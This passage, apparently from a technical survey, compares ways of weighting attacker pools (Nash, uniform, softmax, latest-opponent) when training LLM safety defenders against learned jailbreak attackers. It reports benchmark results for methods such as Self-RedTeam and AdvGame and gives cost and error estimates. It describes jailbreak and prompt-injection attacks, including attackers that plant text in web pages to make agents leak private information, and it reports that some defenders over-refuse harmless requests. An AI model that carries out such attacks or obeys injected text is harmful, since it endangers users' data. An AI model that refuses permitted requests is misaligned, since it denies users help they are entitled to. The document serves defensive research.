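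### Attacks outside the pool

The equilibrium of the invented table guarantees that no attacker in the pool succeeds more than 26% of the time against the 0.6/0.4 mixture of D1 and D2. Suppose someone develops a new attack, $x$. Its success rate against the mixture is $0.6M_{x1}+0.4M_{x2}$, and neither $M_{x1}$ nor $M_{x2}$ is in the table. Whether both are 0 or both are 100, the existing entries are the same and the solver returns the same weights, so the weights contain no information about how well $x$ works.

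Some assumption has to connect new attacks with old ones. A natural one is that a new attack does only a little better than some mixture of the attacks in the pool. Suppose that there are weights $w_i$ and a margin $\varepsilon$ such that

$$M_{xj} \le \sum_i w_i M_{ij} + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every defender } j.$$

Averaging over the defenders' equilibrium mixture then shows that the new attack succeeds at most $26+\varepsilon$ percent of the time. The translation attack from the section on mixing weights succeeds 20% of the time against D1 and 35% against D2, exactly like an even mixture of role-play and encoding, so $\varepsilon$ is 0. The fiction attacker succeeds 40% and 35% of the time. The closest mixture, one-tenth role-play and nine-tenths encoding, falls 12 points short of those rates against each defender, so $\varepsilon$ is 12 and the bound is 38%, which fiction reaches.

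For training, the inequality also has to hold for the new defender, which is much harder to justify. D3 might learn the surface features of role-play and encoding but have no defence against translation, even though translation looks like a mixture of the other two in the old columns.

In experiments, resistance to new attacks improves, but only partly. Wen and colleagues played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other and found that the game gradually stabilised, which they describe as an equilibrium. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender against established attacks that had not been part of the game. The table gives the attack success rates on HarmBench in percent, with GPT-4o as the judge.

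| Attack method | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9 | 11.3 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 24.4 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 25.3 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 35.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 54.7 |

Every attack method became less successful, so the attacker in the game was a useful stand-in for them. But AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded more than half the time against a defender whose game had stabilized, so stability was a poor guide to how safe the defender would be against other attackers.

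Resistance carries over less well when the new attack has a different form. The defender in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* faced only readable attacks in training. PAIR, which also writes readable prompts, succeeded against it far less often than against a Self-RedTeam defender (7.2% compared with 37.2%). GCG, which produces strings of odd characters, succeeded slightly more often (25.3% compared with 23.4%). Liu and colleagues trained their defenders on single messages. An attack spread over several turns succeeded against their 7-billion-parameter model 80% of the time, down from 88%, a difference of four of the 50 harmful requests tested.

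A pool covers more when its attackers differ, and Tava's measurements suggest an easy way to add variety: a developer could save attackers from early in training as well as from the end. Variety fell over each run as a whole, but in two of the three runs it rose first. The spread between attacks on the same request peaked at 41% above its starting level in one of those runs and 66% above it in the other. These early attackers succeed less often, though, so a Nash solver would probably give them little or no weight, and the defender would then see little of the added variety in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead stop training when the attacker's reward levels off, because they expect further training mainly to overfit the defender to a narrow set of strategies.

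A developer might hope to cover unseen attacks by making the defender more cautious. La Malfa and colleagues prove a lower bound on the cost for mosaic attacks. Suppose that some unknown combination of $k$ fragments, out of $n$ possible ones, is harmful. The developer can check $q$ conversations, each containing at most $s$ different fragments, and learn whether each is dangerous. If the defender must recognise the harmful combination with probability at least $1-\eta$, whichever combination it is, then the share of all $k$-fragment combinations that it wrongly refuses is on average at least

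$$1-\eta-\frac{2q\binom{s}{k}+1}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Suppose there are 20 fragments, three of them are harmful in combination, each conversation can contain up to five fragments, and 20 conversations are checked. A 95% guarantee then requires wrongly refusing about 60% of the combinations. This bound assumes that any of the 1,140 possible combinations could be the harmful one. Real attacks have more structure, which is why training on some of them helps against others. But the developer has to discover that structure by testing new attacks, which happens in the attacker-training step of policy-space response oracles.

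### Conditions for the argument to hold

The case for Nash weights is good when training is too short for the defender to learn every attack well, and when the attacks with the highest weights are also the ones that need the most practice. A developer can check whether the weights matter by training two defenders on the same budget, one with uniform weights and one with Nash weights. If both have similar success rates against every attacker, the solver is unnecessary.

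The payoff must also include wrongful refusals, with a penalty the developer would accept, and the attacker must gain whatever the defender loses. Attackers must be able to switch to whichever attack works, or a single success must be serious enough to justify planning for the worst case. The measured success rates must be accurate enough that the weights do not just reflect errors in the table. Every attack the developer still cares about needs a minimum weight, which requires a modified equilibrium.

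The pool needs to be broad enough that new attackers, preferably trained by different methods, rarely do much better than some mixture of the old ones. The new attackers should be tested on the newest defender as well as on those in the table.

Finally, the equilibrium guarantee on the defence side applies to a mixture of defenders, so a developer who releases a single model has to measure that model's worst case. For D3, this is the 11% success rate of the plain requests left out of its training.

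## Equilibrium, uniform and latest-opponent sampling compared

To find out which weighting works best, a developer could train several copies of one defender against the same attackers, varying only how often each attacker appears, and compare the results.

### What a fair test requires

The cleanest comparison uses a fixed pool of attackers. The developer measures them against the existing defenders and computes one set of weights for each rule, such as uniform, Nash, Nash with a floor and newest attacker only. The developer then trains a new defender with each set of weights, using the same starting model, number of dialogues, judge and share of harmless requests. That share matters because a defender that sees fewer harmless requests will probably refuse more, and its lower attack success rate would then look like an effect of the weights.

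Scores against the pool itself would be biased, since each rule trains its defender to do well on a different average. Uniform training minimises the plain average of attack success rates, and Nash training minimises the Nash-weighted average. Attackers from outside the pool, preferably trained by another method, give a more neutral comparison. The developer should report the average and highest success rates among these attackers and use a second judge for scoring. The developer should also test separately for wrongful refusals, using harmless requests worded like attacks.

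Training runs also differ by chance. In the code security experiments in *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), repeated runs of the same method had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If attack success rates vary as much, a developer needs about 35 runs per rule for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point, and about four for a difference of 3 points. Starting every rule from the same random seeds can reduce these numbers, because the developer can then compare runs in pairs.

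Other settings can easily have a much larger effect than the weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues changed one part of their method at a time and trained each version for 300 steps with three seeds. The average attack success rate rose when they switched between updating the attacker and the defender after every step instead of every ten, when they combined the separate rewards in a simpler way, and when they started the attacker from an untrained model. Helpfulness barely changed.

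A second version of the test runs the whole PSRO loop once for each rule. This is closer to how a developer would use the weights, but the results are harder to interpret because the weights now also determine which attackers join the pool. A better final defender could result from stronger attackers or from better proportions.

In their main comparisons, Ma, Wallace and their colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues all change something other than the weights. They usually compare an attacker that learns with one that does not. Several newer studies come closer to a fair test.

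### Pools of attackers with fixed weights

Pahwa and colleagues train four attackers and four defenders at once, each a small set of additional weights on a shared frozen model. Their main task is code review, in which attackers hide a vulnerability in a code change and defenders look for it. They also apply the method to jailbreaks, where attackers rewrite harmful prompts and the defenders are guard models that protect a separate chat model.

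The table compares guards on WildGuardTest, a public set of prompts. The second column gives attack success rates, and the third gives refusals of 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal.

| Guard's training | Attack success (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 36.0 | 2.1 |
| Fixed examples | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| One attacker and one defender | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| Four of each | 5.9 | 3.9 |
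| Four of each, with peer comparison | 4.6 | 3.8 |

Peer comparison changes how the models learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares a model's reward with an average over many different tasks, some easy and some hard. Pahwa and colleagues instead compare it with the reward of another attacker (or another defender) that faced exactly the same task and opponents. If $R_i$ is the reward of model $i$ and $m$ models faced the same conditions, the learning signal is

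$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq i} R_k.$$

A hard task lowers all the rewards together, so its difficulty cancels out.

This experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test. The co-trained versions had the same training budget, the scoring judge was not used in training, a second judge ranked the guards in the same order, and refusals hardly changed. But the experiment tests the size of the pool, and no version tries different weights. Each attacker's reward is the unweighted average of its results against all four defenders. The pool also contains only models that are still learning. Every 50 rounds, a tournament replaces the weakest one with a variation or blend of the others, so the pool does not preserve old attackers as PSRO does.

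The benefit of a larger pool was smaller on code. Going from one attacker and one defender to four of each raised accuracy on unfamiliar applications from 61.4% to 62.5%, and peer comparison raised it further to 64.8%. An ensemble of four defenders trained without a learning opponent reached 62.2%, so most of the gain on code came from the improved learning signal.

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a defender agent that uses web pages to complete tasks, and an attacker that inserts text into those pages to make the agent leak private information. In each episode, the agent faces an attacker drawn uniformly from all the versions saved so far. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, because it would learn little from exploits that work on outdated agents.

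Wang and colleagues keep old attackers to stop the two sides from cycling through the same strategies. They report lower attack success rates against their trained agent than against the original model and agents trained by earlier automated methods. Those comparisons support the method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of uniform sampling.

Uniform sampling from a growing pool also devotes far more total training to early attackers than to late ones. The first attacker appears in every iteration, with a share of 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on. Over 20 iterations, those shares add up to 3.6 iterations' worth of episodes, while the twentieth attacker gets a twentieth of one iteration. The oldest and probably weakest attacker therefore accounts for 72 times as much training as the newest. A developer who wants equal totals would have to sample new attackers more heavily when they arrive.

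A Nash solver would not apply directly to this game. Wang and colleagues describe it as zero-sum, but both sides receive a reward of −1 when the agent fails its task without leaking anything.

Training against a pool of defenders can also help an attacker. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), an attacker trained against several defenders succeeded more often against all three test models than an attacker trained against one. An attacker trained with neither a learning defender nor a reward for variety did best against the weaker of two models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, but succeeded only 2.8% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. As with GPT-Red, this is evidence for training against varied opponents, but it doesn't show how often to use each one.

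### Weights that follow the defender in training

A developer can also adjust the weights while the defender learns. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the weights on individual training examples. Its method, WARDEN, generates attacks in an existing way but weights them unequally, because an equal average can hide a few severe failures. The attacks are small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, so there are no separate attackers to choose between.

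The same idea works for a pool, where researchers call it *worst-group optimisation*. Let $s_i(\theta)$ be attacker $i$'s success rate against a defender with parameters $\theta$, and let $u$ be the uniform weights. The defender minimises

$$\max_{p:\,D(p\,\|\,u)\le\rho}\; \sum_i p_i\, s_i(\theta),$$

where $D$ measures how far the weights $p$ are from uniform and $\rho$ sets the limit. At $\rho=0$ this is uniform sampling. With a large enough $\rho$, all the weight goes to whichever attack currently works best. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and the limit lies in between, the solution is softmax weighting, with a temperature determined by $\rho$.

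These weights address one of the previous section's objections to Nash weights, because $s_i(\theta)$ measures attacks against the defender in training rather than against finished defenders, as a payoff table does. If plain requests begin to succeed, their weight rises during the same run.

The rule also gives more training to attacks that are harder to learn to resist. In the earlier example, role-play's success rate halves with every 1,000 dialogues and encoding's with every 3,000. A developer who always trains on the more successful attack will spend about 2,500 of 10,000 dialogues on role-play and 7,500 on encoding. Both success rates end at 8.8%, the lowest worst-case rate this budget allows. The developer could not have found this split from the example's one-column payoff table.

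The rule works poorly, though, when the defender cannot learn to block an attack. Suppose the success rate of encoding never falls below 20%, and that of role-play reaches 20% after about 1,300 dialogues. From then on, the rule assigns nearly all the training dialogues to encoding, whose success rate doesn't fall any further, and leaves role-play at 20% when more training could have nearly eliminated it. Giving each attacker a minimum weight reduces the problem. The developer could also base the weights on how much each attack's success rate could still fall, if they can estimate it.

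A *bandit algorithm* can set such weights without separate measurements. It uses the results of training dialogues, each of which shows only whether the attacker drawn for it succeeded. To avoid underestimating rare attackers, the algorithm divides each success by the probability of drawing that attacker, so a success by an attacker drawn 10% of the time counts as ten. It can then update the weights as Hedge does, with some uniform sampling so that every attacker keeps appearing. The estimates are noisy for rarely drawn attackers, and early results go out of date as the defender improves.

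### Controlled comparisons in other domains

#### A simulated cyber-defence game

Cadet and colleagues compared uniform and softmax weights directly. In their game, based on FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer resource, and neither sees when the other takes it. At each of 100 steps, a player may wait, give up 1 point to check who has control, or give up 2 points to seize it. Each step in control earns 1 point.

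Flip-PSRO trains a small neural network as the defender against five scripted attackers, including one that strikes at regular intervals and one that strikes in bursts. The pool stays fixed in the main experiment, so only the weights differ between rules. The three softmax rules give more weight to attackers that the current defender handles badly. Two of these rules count a game as won if the defender holds the resource for more than a set share of the time, 50% in one rule and 70% in the other. The third measures how far the defender falls short of a specialist trained against that attacker alone.

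The table gives the defender's rewards (higher is better). The unseen attackers use the same kinds of script as the training attackers, but with different timing. "One at a time" means training against each attacker in turn, which is much like latest-opponent training except that the attackers here do not learn.

| Training rule | Training attackers, average | Training attackers, worst | Unseen attackers, average | Unseen attackers, worst |
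|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 23.2 | 9.2 | 14.2 | −19.0 |
| Uniform | 25.8 | 9.3 | 27.2 | −11.0 |
| Softmax, 50% control | 31.1 | 16.4 | 32.3 | 4.2 |
| Softmax, 70% control | 27.4 | 9.3 | 20.1 | −12.4 |
| Softmax, gap from specialist | 28.9 | 22.2 | not given | not given |

The one-at-a-time defender seems to have forgotten some of what it learned. It scored 23.5 against the last attacker in its sequence, almost equal to the specialist's 23.7. But it scored 9.2 against the burst attacker, which came second in the sequence, while the specialist scored 42.0 and the uniformly trained defender scored 26.7. The uniformly trained defender also earned nearly twice the one-at-a-time defender's average reward against unseen attackers.

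The case for softmax over uniform weights is weaker. All three softmax rules did better on average than uniform sampling against the training attackers, but against unseen attackers the 50% rule did better and the 70% rule did worse. Those two rules differ only in how they define a win. A red-team developer makes a similar choice when deciding how severe a reply must be before the judge calls it unsafe, and that choice could matter more than the choice of solver. The rule based on specialists had the best worst-case result against the training attackers, but Cadet and colleagues say it also struggled with unseen ones.

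The reported ranges cover variation between episodes of play, and each rule appears to have had only one training run, so some of these gaps may be luck. Two of the seven unseen attackers produced almost the same scores as each other under every rule, so they are effectively one test. No version used Nash weights.

Cadet and colleagues also tried adding earlier versions of the defender to the pool, with uniform weights and a lower penalty for checking. The defender then performed worse against the scripted opponents because its training concentrated on beating those earlier versions. Adding a policy to a uniform pool reduces training against the others, even when training against the new policy helps little.

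#### Meta-solvers written by a language model

Li and colleagues ran a much cleaner comparison of weights. They used games small enough to calculate every payoff and best response exactly, such as simple versions of poker and Liar's Dice. They ran each meta-solver for 100 rounds of PSRO. Because there was no training noise, any difference in final exploitability came from the weights.

Their language model wrote a complicated rule, which they then tested by removing parts. The simplified version, *projection matching*, is a small change to regret matching. Ordinary regret matching compares each policy's result with the result of the current mixture. Projection matching compares it with the plain average over the pool:

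$$g_i = u_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}u_k,$$

where $u_i$ is policy $i$'s result against the opponents' current weights. The rule then turns the running totals of these differences into weights as regret matching does, and averages the weights over all the steps.

On the invented table of three attackers and two defenders, the first step gives the same attack weights as regret matching, 0.68 for role-play and 0.32 for encoding. The defenders move entirely to D1. Against D1, the attackers' success rates are 10, 30 and 5, with an average of 15, so role-play's total falls from 9.5 to 4.5 and encoding's rises from 4.5 to 19.5. The next weights are 0.19 and 0.81, close to the equilibrium's 0.2 and 0.8. Ordinary regret matching would give 0.15 and 0.85. The new weights are this close to equilibrium partly by luck, and Li and colleagues offer no proof that the rule converges.

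They compared the original and simplified rules with uniform weights, Nash weights (in two-player games), projected replicator dynamics, AlphaRank and regret matching. Both new rules finished in the top three in all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 12. So neither uniform nor Nash weighting is the best general choice, even under ideal conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' Goofspiel experiment, which used learned responses, Nash weights also ended only slightly ahead of uniform weights.

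Concentrating on whichever policy works best now can increase exploitability. The original rule blended regret-based weights with a softmax that favoured the best single policy. When Li and colleagues kept only the softmax, exploitability in a typical test game rose by a factor of about 19. When they kept only the regret-based part, it fell slightly. Cadet and colleagues reported more favourable results for softmax, but they used a fixed pool, so the weights did not have to guide the search for new policies.

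The simplified rule uses the same averaged weights for training and evaluation, so the separate rules the language model had invented for each were unnecessary. The improvement over the original rule was also modest, with about 13% lower exploitability in a typical test game.

This test leaves out the difficult parts of red-teaming. A language model attacker is never an exact best response, its success rate is always an estimate, and the developer cares about attackers that the algorithm never found. The four games used in the search also came from the same families as many of the test games. Still, these experiments show that weights can make a large difference when best responses and payoffs are exact.

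#### Uniform adversaries in robot control

Uniform pools were used earlier in robotics. In 2020 Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues studied controllers for simulated robots that had to cope with disturbances from a learned adversary. A new adversary could often defeat a controller trained against only one. Training several adversaries and drawing one uniformly made the controllers more robust, including to changes in the robot's physics that were absent from training. Like Pahwa and colleagues, they compared one adversary with several, so their result supports using a pool but doesn't test how to weight it.

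### Training language models without a meta-solver

Several of the strongest published results for small language models come from training against the current opponent. Wen and colleagues freeze the attacker while the defender learns, then reverse the roles, and keep no archive of earlier versions. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, which otherwise have little in common, also use no payoff table.

#### Self-RedTeam

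In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as an attack and then answers that attack. Each role reasons before it writes, and the other role sees only the final text. A judge scores the exchange, and both roles' rewards update the same weights.

Liu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about the zero-sum game between the two roles. Suppose the judge gives unsafe replies a negative reward and a plain refusal a reward of zero. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's average reward $V^*$ must be at least zero, since otherwise it would do better by refusing everything. The attacker cannot lower that average by switching to any single prompt. Therefore, for every prompt $x$,

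$$r\big(x,\pi_D^*(x)\big) \;\ge\; V^* \;\ge\; 0,$$

and the defender's reply is safe. If the defender chooses its replies at random, the inequality covers only its average reward on each prompt. An occasional unsafe reply is then still possible on prompts that the attacker never sends, a gap that Wen and colleagues' pointwise best response closes.

Unlike the equilibrium of a payoff table, this equilibrium covers every message anyone could write. But the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches it. Training against the latest opponent can cycle, as it does on the invented table, without contradicting the theorem. The theorem is therefore not evidence for or against using a solver.

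The experiments compare self-play with training only one role. In the defender-only version, the model learns from a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results, all in percentages, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Versions with "chat data" also train on ordinary instructions to preserve conversation quality. AlpacaEval measures this quality as a win rate against GPT-4o's answers.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, DAN | Attack success, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
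|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, chat data | 50.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, chat data | 37.2 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

Self-play roughly halves the attack success rate on all three benchmarks compared with training on fixed attacks, but the resulting model refuses slightly more harmless requests. Adding chat data restores conversation quality but reduces the safety gain, which disappears on DAN. Self-play without chat data also used about 50% more training samples than the defender-only version, so some of its advantage may come from extra training.

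Other researchers have also tested whether a learning attacker helps. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) uses a fixed attacker as one of its baselines for tool-using agents. In Pahwa and colleagues' code experiments, accuracy on unfamiliar applications fell from 64.8% to 60.8% when the attackers stopped learning.

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. This attacker repeated one tactic and preserved the original request's intent only about 60% of the time. Self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning, and their effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 for attacks trained against the fixed defender.

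More varied attacks did not always produce a safer defender. Self-play without private reasoning had the least varied attacks, yet the 14-billion-parameter defender it produced was about as safe as the one trained with private reasoning, with attack success rates of 30.8% on WildJailbreak, 8.2% on DAN and 3.1% on HarmBench. However, with Llama-3.1-8B, the version without private reasoning answered only 52.8% of harmless requests, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

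#### AdvGame

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* presents AdvGame, which uses separate attacker and defender models, each with its own reward. The paper argues that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked cannot also be a safe defender, so the two should not share weights.

AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to disguise one kind of request as the other. If the attacker instead earned whatever the defender lost, it could win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which neither helps with a harmless request nor handles a harmful one well. A further check rejects attacks that change the subject.

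AdvGame's judge picks the better of two replies without scoring them. The defender learns to prefer the winning reply, and the attacker learns in a similar way from pairs of attacks. A second version of AdvGame uses numerical scores, which makes it more like Self-RedTeam. The table compares the defenders on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with attack success and answered requests in percent. Arena-Hard measures how well a model answers difficult ordinary questions.

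| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| AdvGame, scores | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 | 15.0 | 93.6 | 51.5 |
| AdvGame, comparisons | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 94.4 | 61.3 |

The full method is far safer than Self-RedTeam and better at ordinary questions, but it refuses another 4% of harmless requests. Much of its lead depends on judging by comparison. When the judge gives scores instead, AdvGame barely beats Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and DAN, though it still does much better on WildJailbreak and PAIR. Separate models and separate rewards may explain the remaining gaps, but AdvGame also used a larger judge, so the table cannot isolate the effect of either.

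The comparison is less one-sided on Llama-3.1-8B. AdvGame reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, while Self-RedTeam reduced it to 11.5%. But DAN attacks succeeded 42.0% of the time against AdvGame and 32.3% against Self-RedTeam. Both defenders refused far too many harmless requests, answering only 69.9% and 72.8% of those in WildJailbreak, respectively. The version of AdvGame with scores reduced the success rate of DAN attacks to 0.3% but answered fewer than half of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

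The two papers report different results for Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered attack success on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The AdvGame paper tested the released model and found no improvement, with attack success at 36.3% before and after training. It used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply was harmful, not whether it was a refusal. A change of judge can therefore erase a 17-point gain, which is much larger than any effect of how the attackers were weighted in the language model experiments above.

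#### What a solver would have to add

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame show that a developer can make a small model much safer without computing equilibrium weights. It is therefore more useful to compare a solver with a good latest-opponent method than with the untrained model, which is too easy a baseline. Neither paper reports results with a solver, so they don't show whether adding one would help.

Both methods also get some variety from other sources. Self-RedTeam's attacker starts from thousands of different requests. AdvGame generates its training text with a moving average of each model's recent weights, so neither side trains against only the other's newest version. This resembles the averaging in fictitious play, although averaging the weights of networks is not the same as drawing opponents from a mixture. The AdvGame paper reports that the defender became less safe when the newest models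 replaced the averages. That change also affected the replies that the defender learned from, so it isn't a clean test of latest-opponent training.

The benchmarks do not directly test whether a defender forgets how to resist earlier opponents, which is the problem a solver is supposed to fix. A developer could test for this by saving attackers throughout a Self-RedTeam or AdvGame run and playing all of them against the final defender, as Wallace and colleagues did with GPT-Red. If the old attackers all fail, a pool of them would add little. If some still succeed, the developer could first add the saved attackers to training with uniform weights, which requires no payoff table, and then test whether Nash weights do better.

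## What the payoff table and the pool cost

A developer choosing between Nash weights and simpler rules also has to consider what each one costs to run. The PSRO loop with Nash weights has four costs:

- training a new attacker and a new defender in every iteration
- playing attackers against defenders to fill the payoff table
- solving the table
- storing the pool and loading its models as opponents

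Solving the game takes almost no compute. Any growing pool requires training and storing attackers, even if the developer samples from it uniformly. The main extra work for Nash weights is therefore filling in the payoff table.

### An estimate for 15 iterations

Ma and colleagues needed about 20,000 three-round dialogues to train each best response. Fifteen iterations, each training two new models, therefore take about 600,000 dialogues. By the end, each pool holds 16 models and the table has 256 entries. They don't report how many dialogues they used for each entry. Assuming 200 per entry, the whole table takes 51,200 dialogues, or about 8.5% of the number used in training.

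The table takes an even smaller share of the computing, because its dialogues need no gradient updates. Calculating gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forward over the same text. PPO also needs a critic, a model that predicts rewards, which here was another 3-billion-parameter model. The table's dialogues use only the attacker, the defender and the judge.

The next table compares three rules over 15 iterations. The last row is for a training run late in the process.

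| Cost | Latest opponent | Uniform sampling | Nash weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dialogues | up to 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Table dialogues | 0 | 0 | 51,200 |
| Models kept | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Opponents loaded in one run | 1 | about 15 | perhaps 2 or 3 |

Latest-opponent training avoids both the table and the pool. It can also continue from the current models instead of restarting each time, so it may need far fewer than 600,000 dialogues. With Nash weights, a training run needs to load only the opponents with positive weight, which is a small advantage over uniform sampling.

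The table requires more dialogues relative to training when the pool is fixed and the developer trains only one new defender. With ten attackers, three existing defenders and 200 dialogues per entry, the table takes 6,000 dialogues, which is 30% of the 20,000 needed for the training run. Uniform sampling would not require these 6,000 dialogues because it does not use the table.

The payoff table also grows with the square of the pool size. If each side has $n$ models, adding one to each side creates $2n+1$ new entries. Going from 15 to 16 models per side adds 31 entries, which take 6,200 dialogues to fill, compared with 40,000 to train the two new models. At these rates, filling the new entries takes more dialogues than training the new models once each side has about 100 models.

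This assumes that old entries stay valid, as they do when every model in the pool is frozen. In a pool of styles that share one attacker, further training can change every row. Measuring the whole table afresh at each size from one-by-one to 16-by-16 would take 1,496 entries and 299,200 dialogues, about half the training total.

Testing the final pool against new attackers requires extra dialogues under any rule. Training five new attackers for 20,000 dialogues each would take 100,000 dialogues, about twice as many as the payoff table needs.

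### Sampling error

An entry based on $N$ independent dialogues with a true success rate of $s$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}.$$

With a success rate of 30% over 200 dialogues, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. An error this large would hardly matter in a report on one model's safety, but it can change Nash weights a great deal. For example, the developer might measure encoding's two entries in the invented table with errors of 3 points in opposite directions.

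| Encoding's measured rates (D1, D2) | Role-play's Nash weight | Value of the measured game (%) | Rate the weights really guarantee (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20 (correct) | 0.20 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 33, 17 | 0.29 | 26.4 | 24.3 |
| 27, 23 | 0.09 | 25.5 | 22.7 |

The value of the game barely changes between the two cases, but role-play's weight can differ by a factor of three. If the next defender trains on 20,000 dialogues, about 5,700 of them would be role-play in one case and 1,800 in the other.

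The last column shows that the wrong weights are still fairly good attack mixtures against D1 and D2. In general, if every entry is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the measured value is at most $\varepsilon$ too low and the weights guarantee at least the measured value minus $\varepsilon$, so they fall short of the best guarantee by at most $2\varepsilon$. But this bound covers only the old defenders, and D3 is trained on the attack mixture that the weights define, so errors in the weights can still affect what it learns.

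With 200 dialogues per entry, the combined errors in the four role-play and encoding entries give role-play's weight a standard error of about 0.07. Reducing that to 0.02 would take about 2,500 dialogues per entry. A 16-by-16 table with the same precision throughout would take 640,000 dialogues, more than all the training. Near-copies take even more dialogues per attack to tell apart. If one attack succeeds 51% of the time and another 50%, a developer needs about 20,000 dialogues for each, as many as a complete training run, to separate them by two standard errors.

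Two hundred three-round dialogues provide less information than 600 independent exchanges because the outcomes of rounds within a dialogue are related. Ma and colleagues describe "multi-round amplification", in which a high success rate early in a dialogue tends to rise in later rounds and a low one tends to fall. Using the same opening prompts for every entry helps, because the weights depend on differences between entries and an unusually easy or hard set of prompts affects them all.

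Solving a table takes so little compute that a developer can also draw many plausible tables from the measured rates and their errors, solve each one and see how much the weights vary. If the weights vary widely, averaging them is safer than trusting a single solution. The average also divides weight among attackers that cannot be told apart from the data.

### Judge error

More dialogues reduce sampling error but do nothing about a judge that makes consistent mistakes. If the judge flags a share $f$ of safe replies and misses a share $m$ of unsafe ones, the measured success rate is

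$$\hat{s} = f + (1-f-m)\,s.$$

If $f$ and $m$ are the same for every entry and the judge is better than chance, the errors only shift and rescale the whole table, so the Nash weights don't change. The weights can change when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose it wrongly flags 6.5% of D2's safe replies and makes no other mistakes. Encoding's measured rate against D2 rises from 20% to 25.2%, role-play's rises from 50% to 53.3%, and role-play's Nash weight falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

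*SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026), a study of defences against prompt injection, found errors on about this scale in a standard test. Each test case has a word that should appear only if the model obeys the injected instruction. The official rule counts an attack as successful even if the word appears only inside another one, such as "cat" in "indicate". When the researchers checked 1,024 outputs by hand, they found that the rule had counted 67 false successes and missed no real ones. A rule like this would probably penalise a defender that writes long replies, because longer replies are more likely to contain an accidental match.

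Chen and colleagues instead put nine questions to three language models and counted a success only when all nine answers agreed. This rule made no mistakes on the same outputs, but applying it to every reply in the 51,200 table dialogues would take about 1.4 million judge calls. A rule that takes little compute and misses no successes can reduce that number by screening out most of the failures first. Another option is to check a sample of each defender's replies by hand, estimate $f$ and $m$ for that defender and solve the equation above for $s$.

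### Measuring fewer entries

Some entries in the payoff table need much less precision than others. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for choosing which matches to play next when the meta-solver is AlphaRank. The version of AlphaRank used in the paper requires only whether a player would do better or worse by switching policies while the opponent's policy stays the same.

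1. List all such comparisons.
2. Choose an entry that appears in an unresolved comparison and play a match.
3. Update that entry's average and its confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true value.
4. Remove a comparison from the list when its two intervals no longer overlap.
5. Stop when the list is empty.

The invented table has nine comparisons, and a simulated football game with ten agents had 900. The number of matches needed for each comparison grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many matches.

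Without adaptive sampling, Rowland and colleagues needed on the order of 1,000 matches per entry to get reasonably accurate rankings in the football game and a small poker game. At that rate, a 16-by-16 table would need about 256,000 dialogues. In randomly generated games, adaptive sampling with looser confidence intervals needed roughly a tenth as many matches as the versions with stricter intervals, and its error rate was still fairly low. In the football game, some of the stricter versions used most of their 100,000 matches on a few close comparisons and left many others unresolved.

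Nash weights depend on the size of the entries as well as their order, so computing them takes more information. The measurement errors in the table above move role-play's Nash weight from 0.09 to 0.29, even though they do not reverse any comparison that AlphaRank uses.

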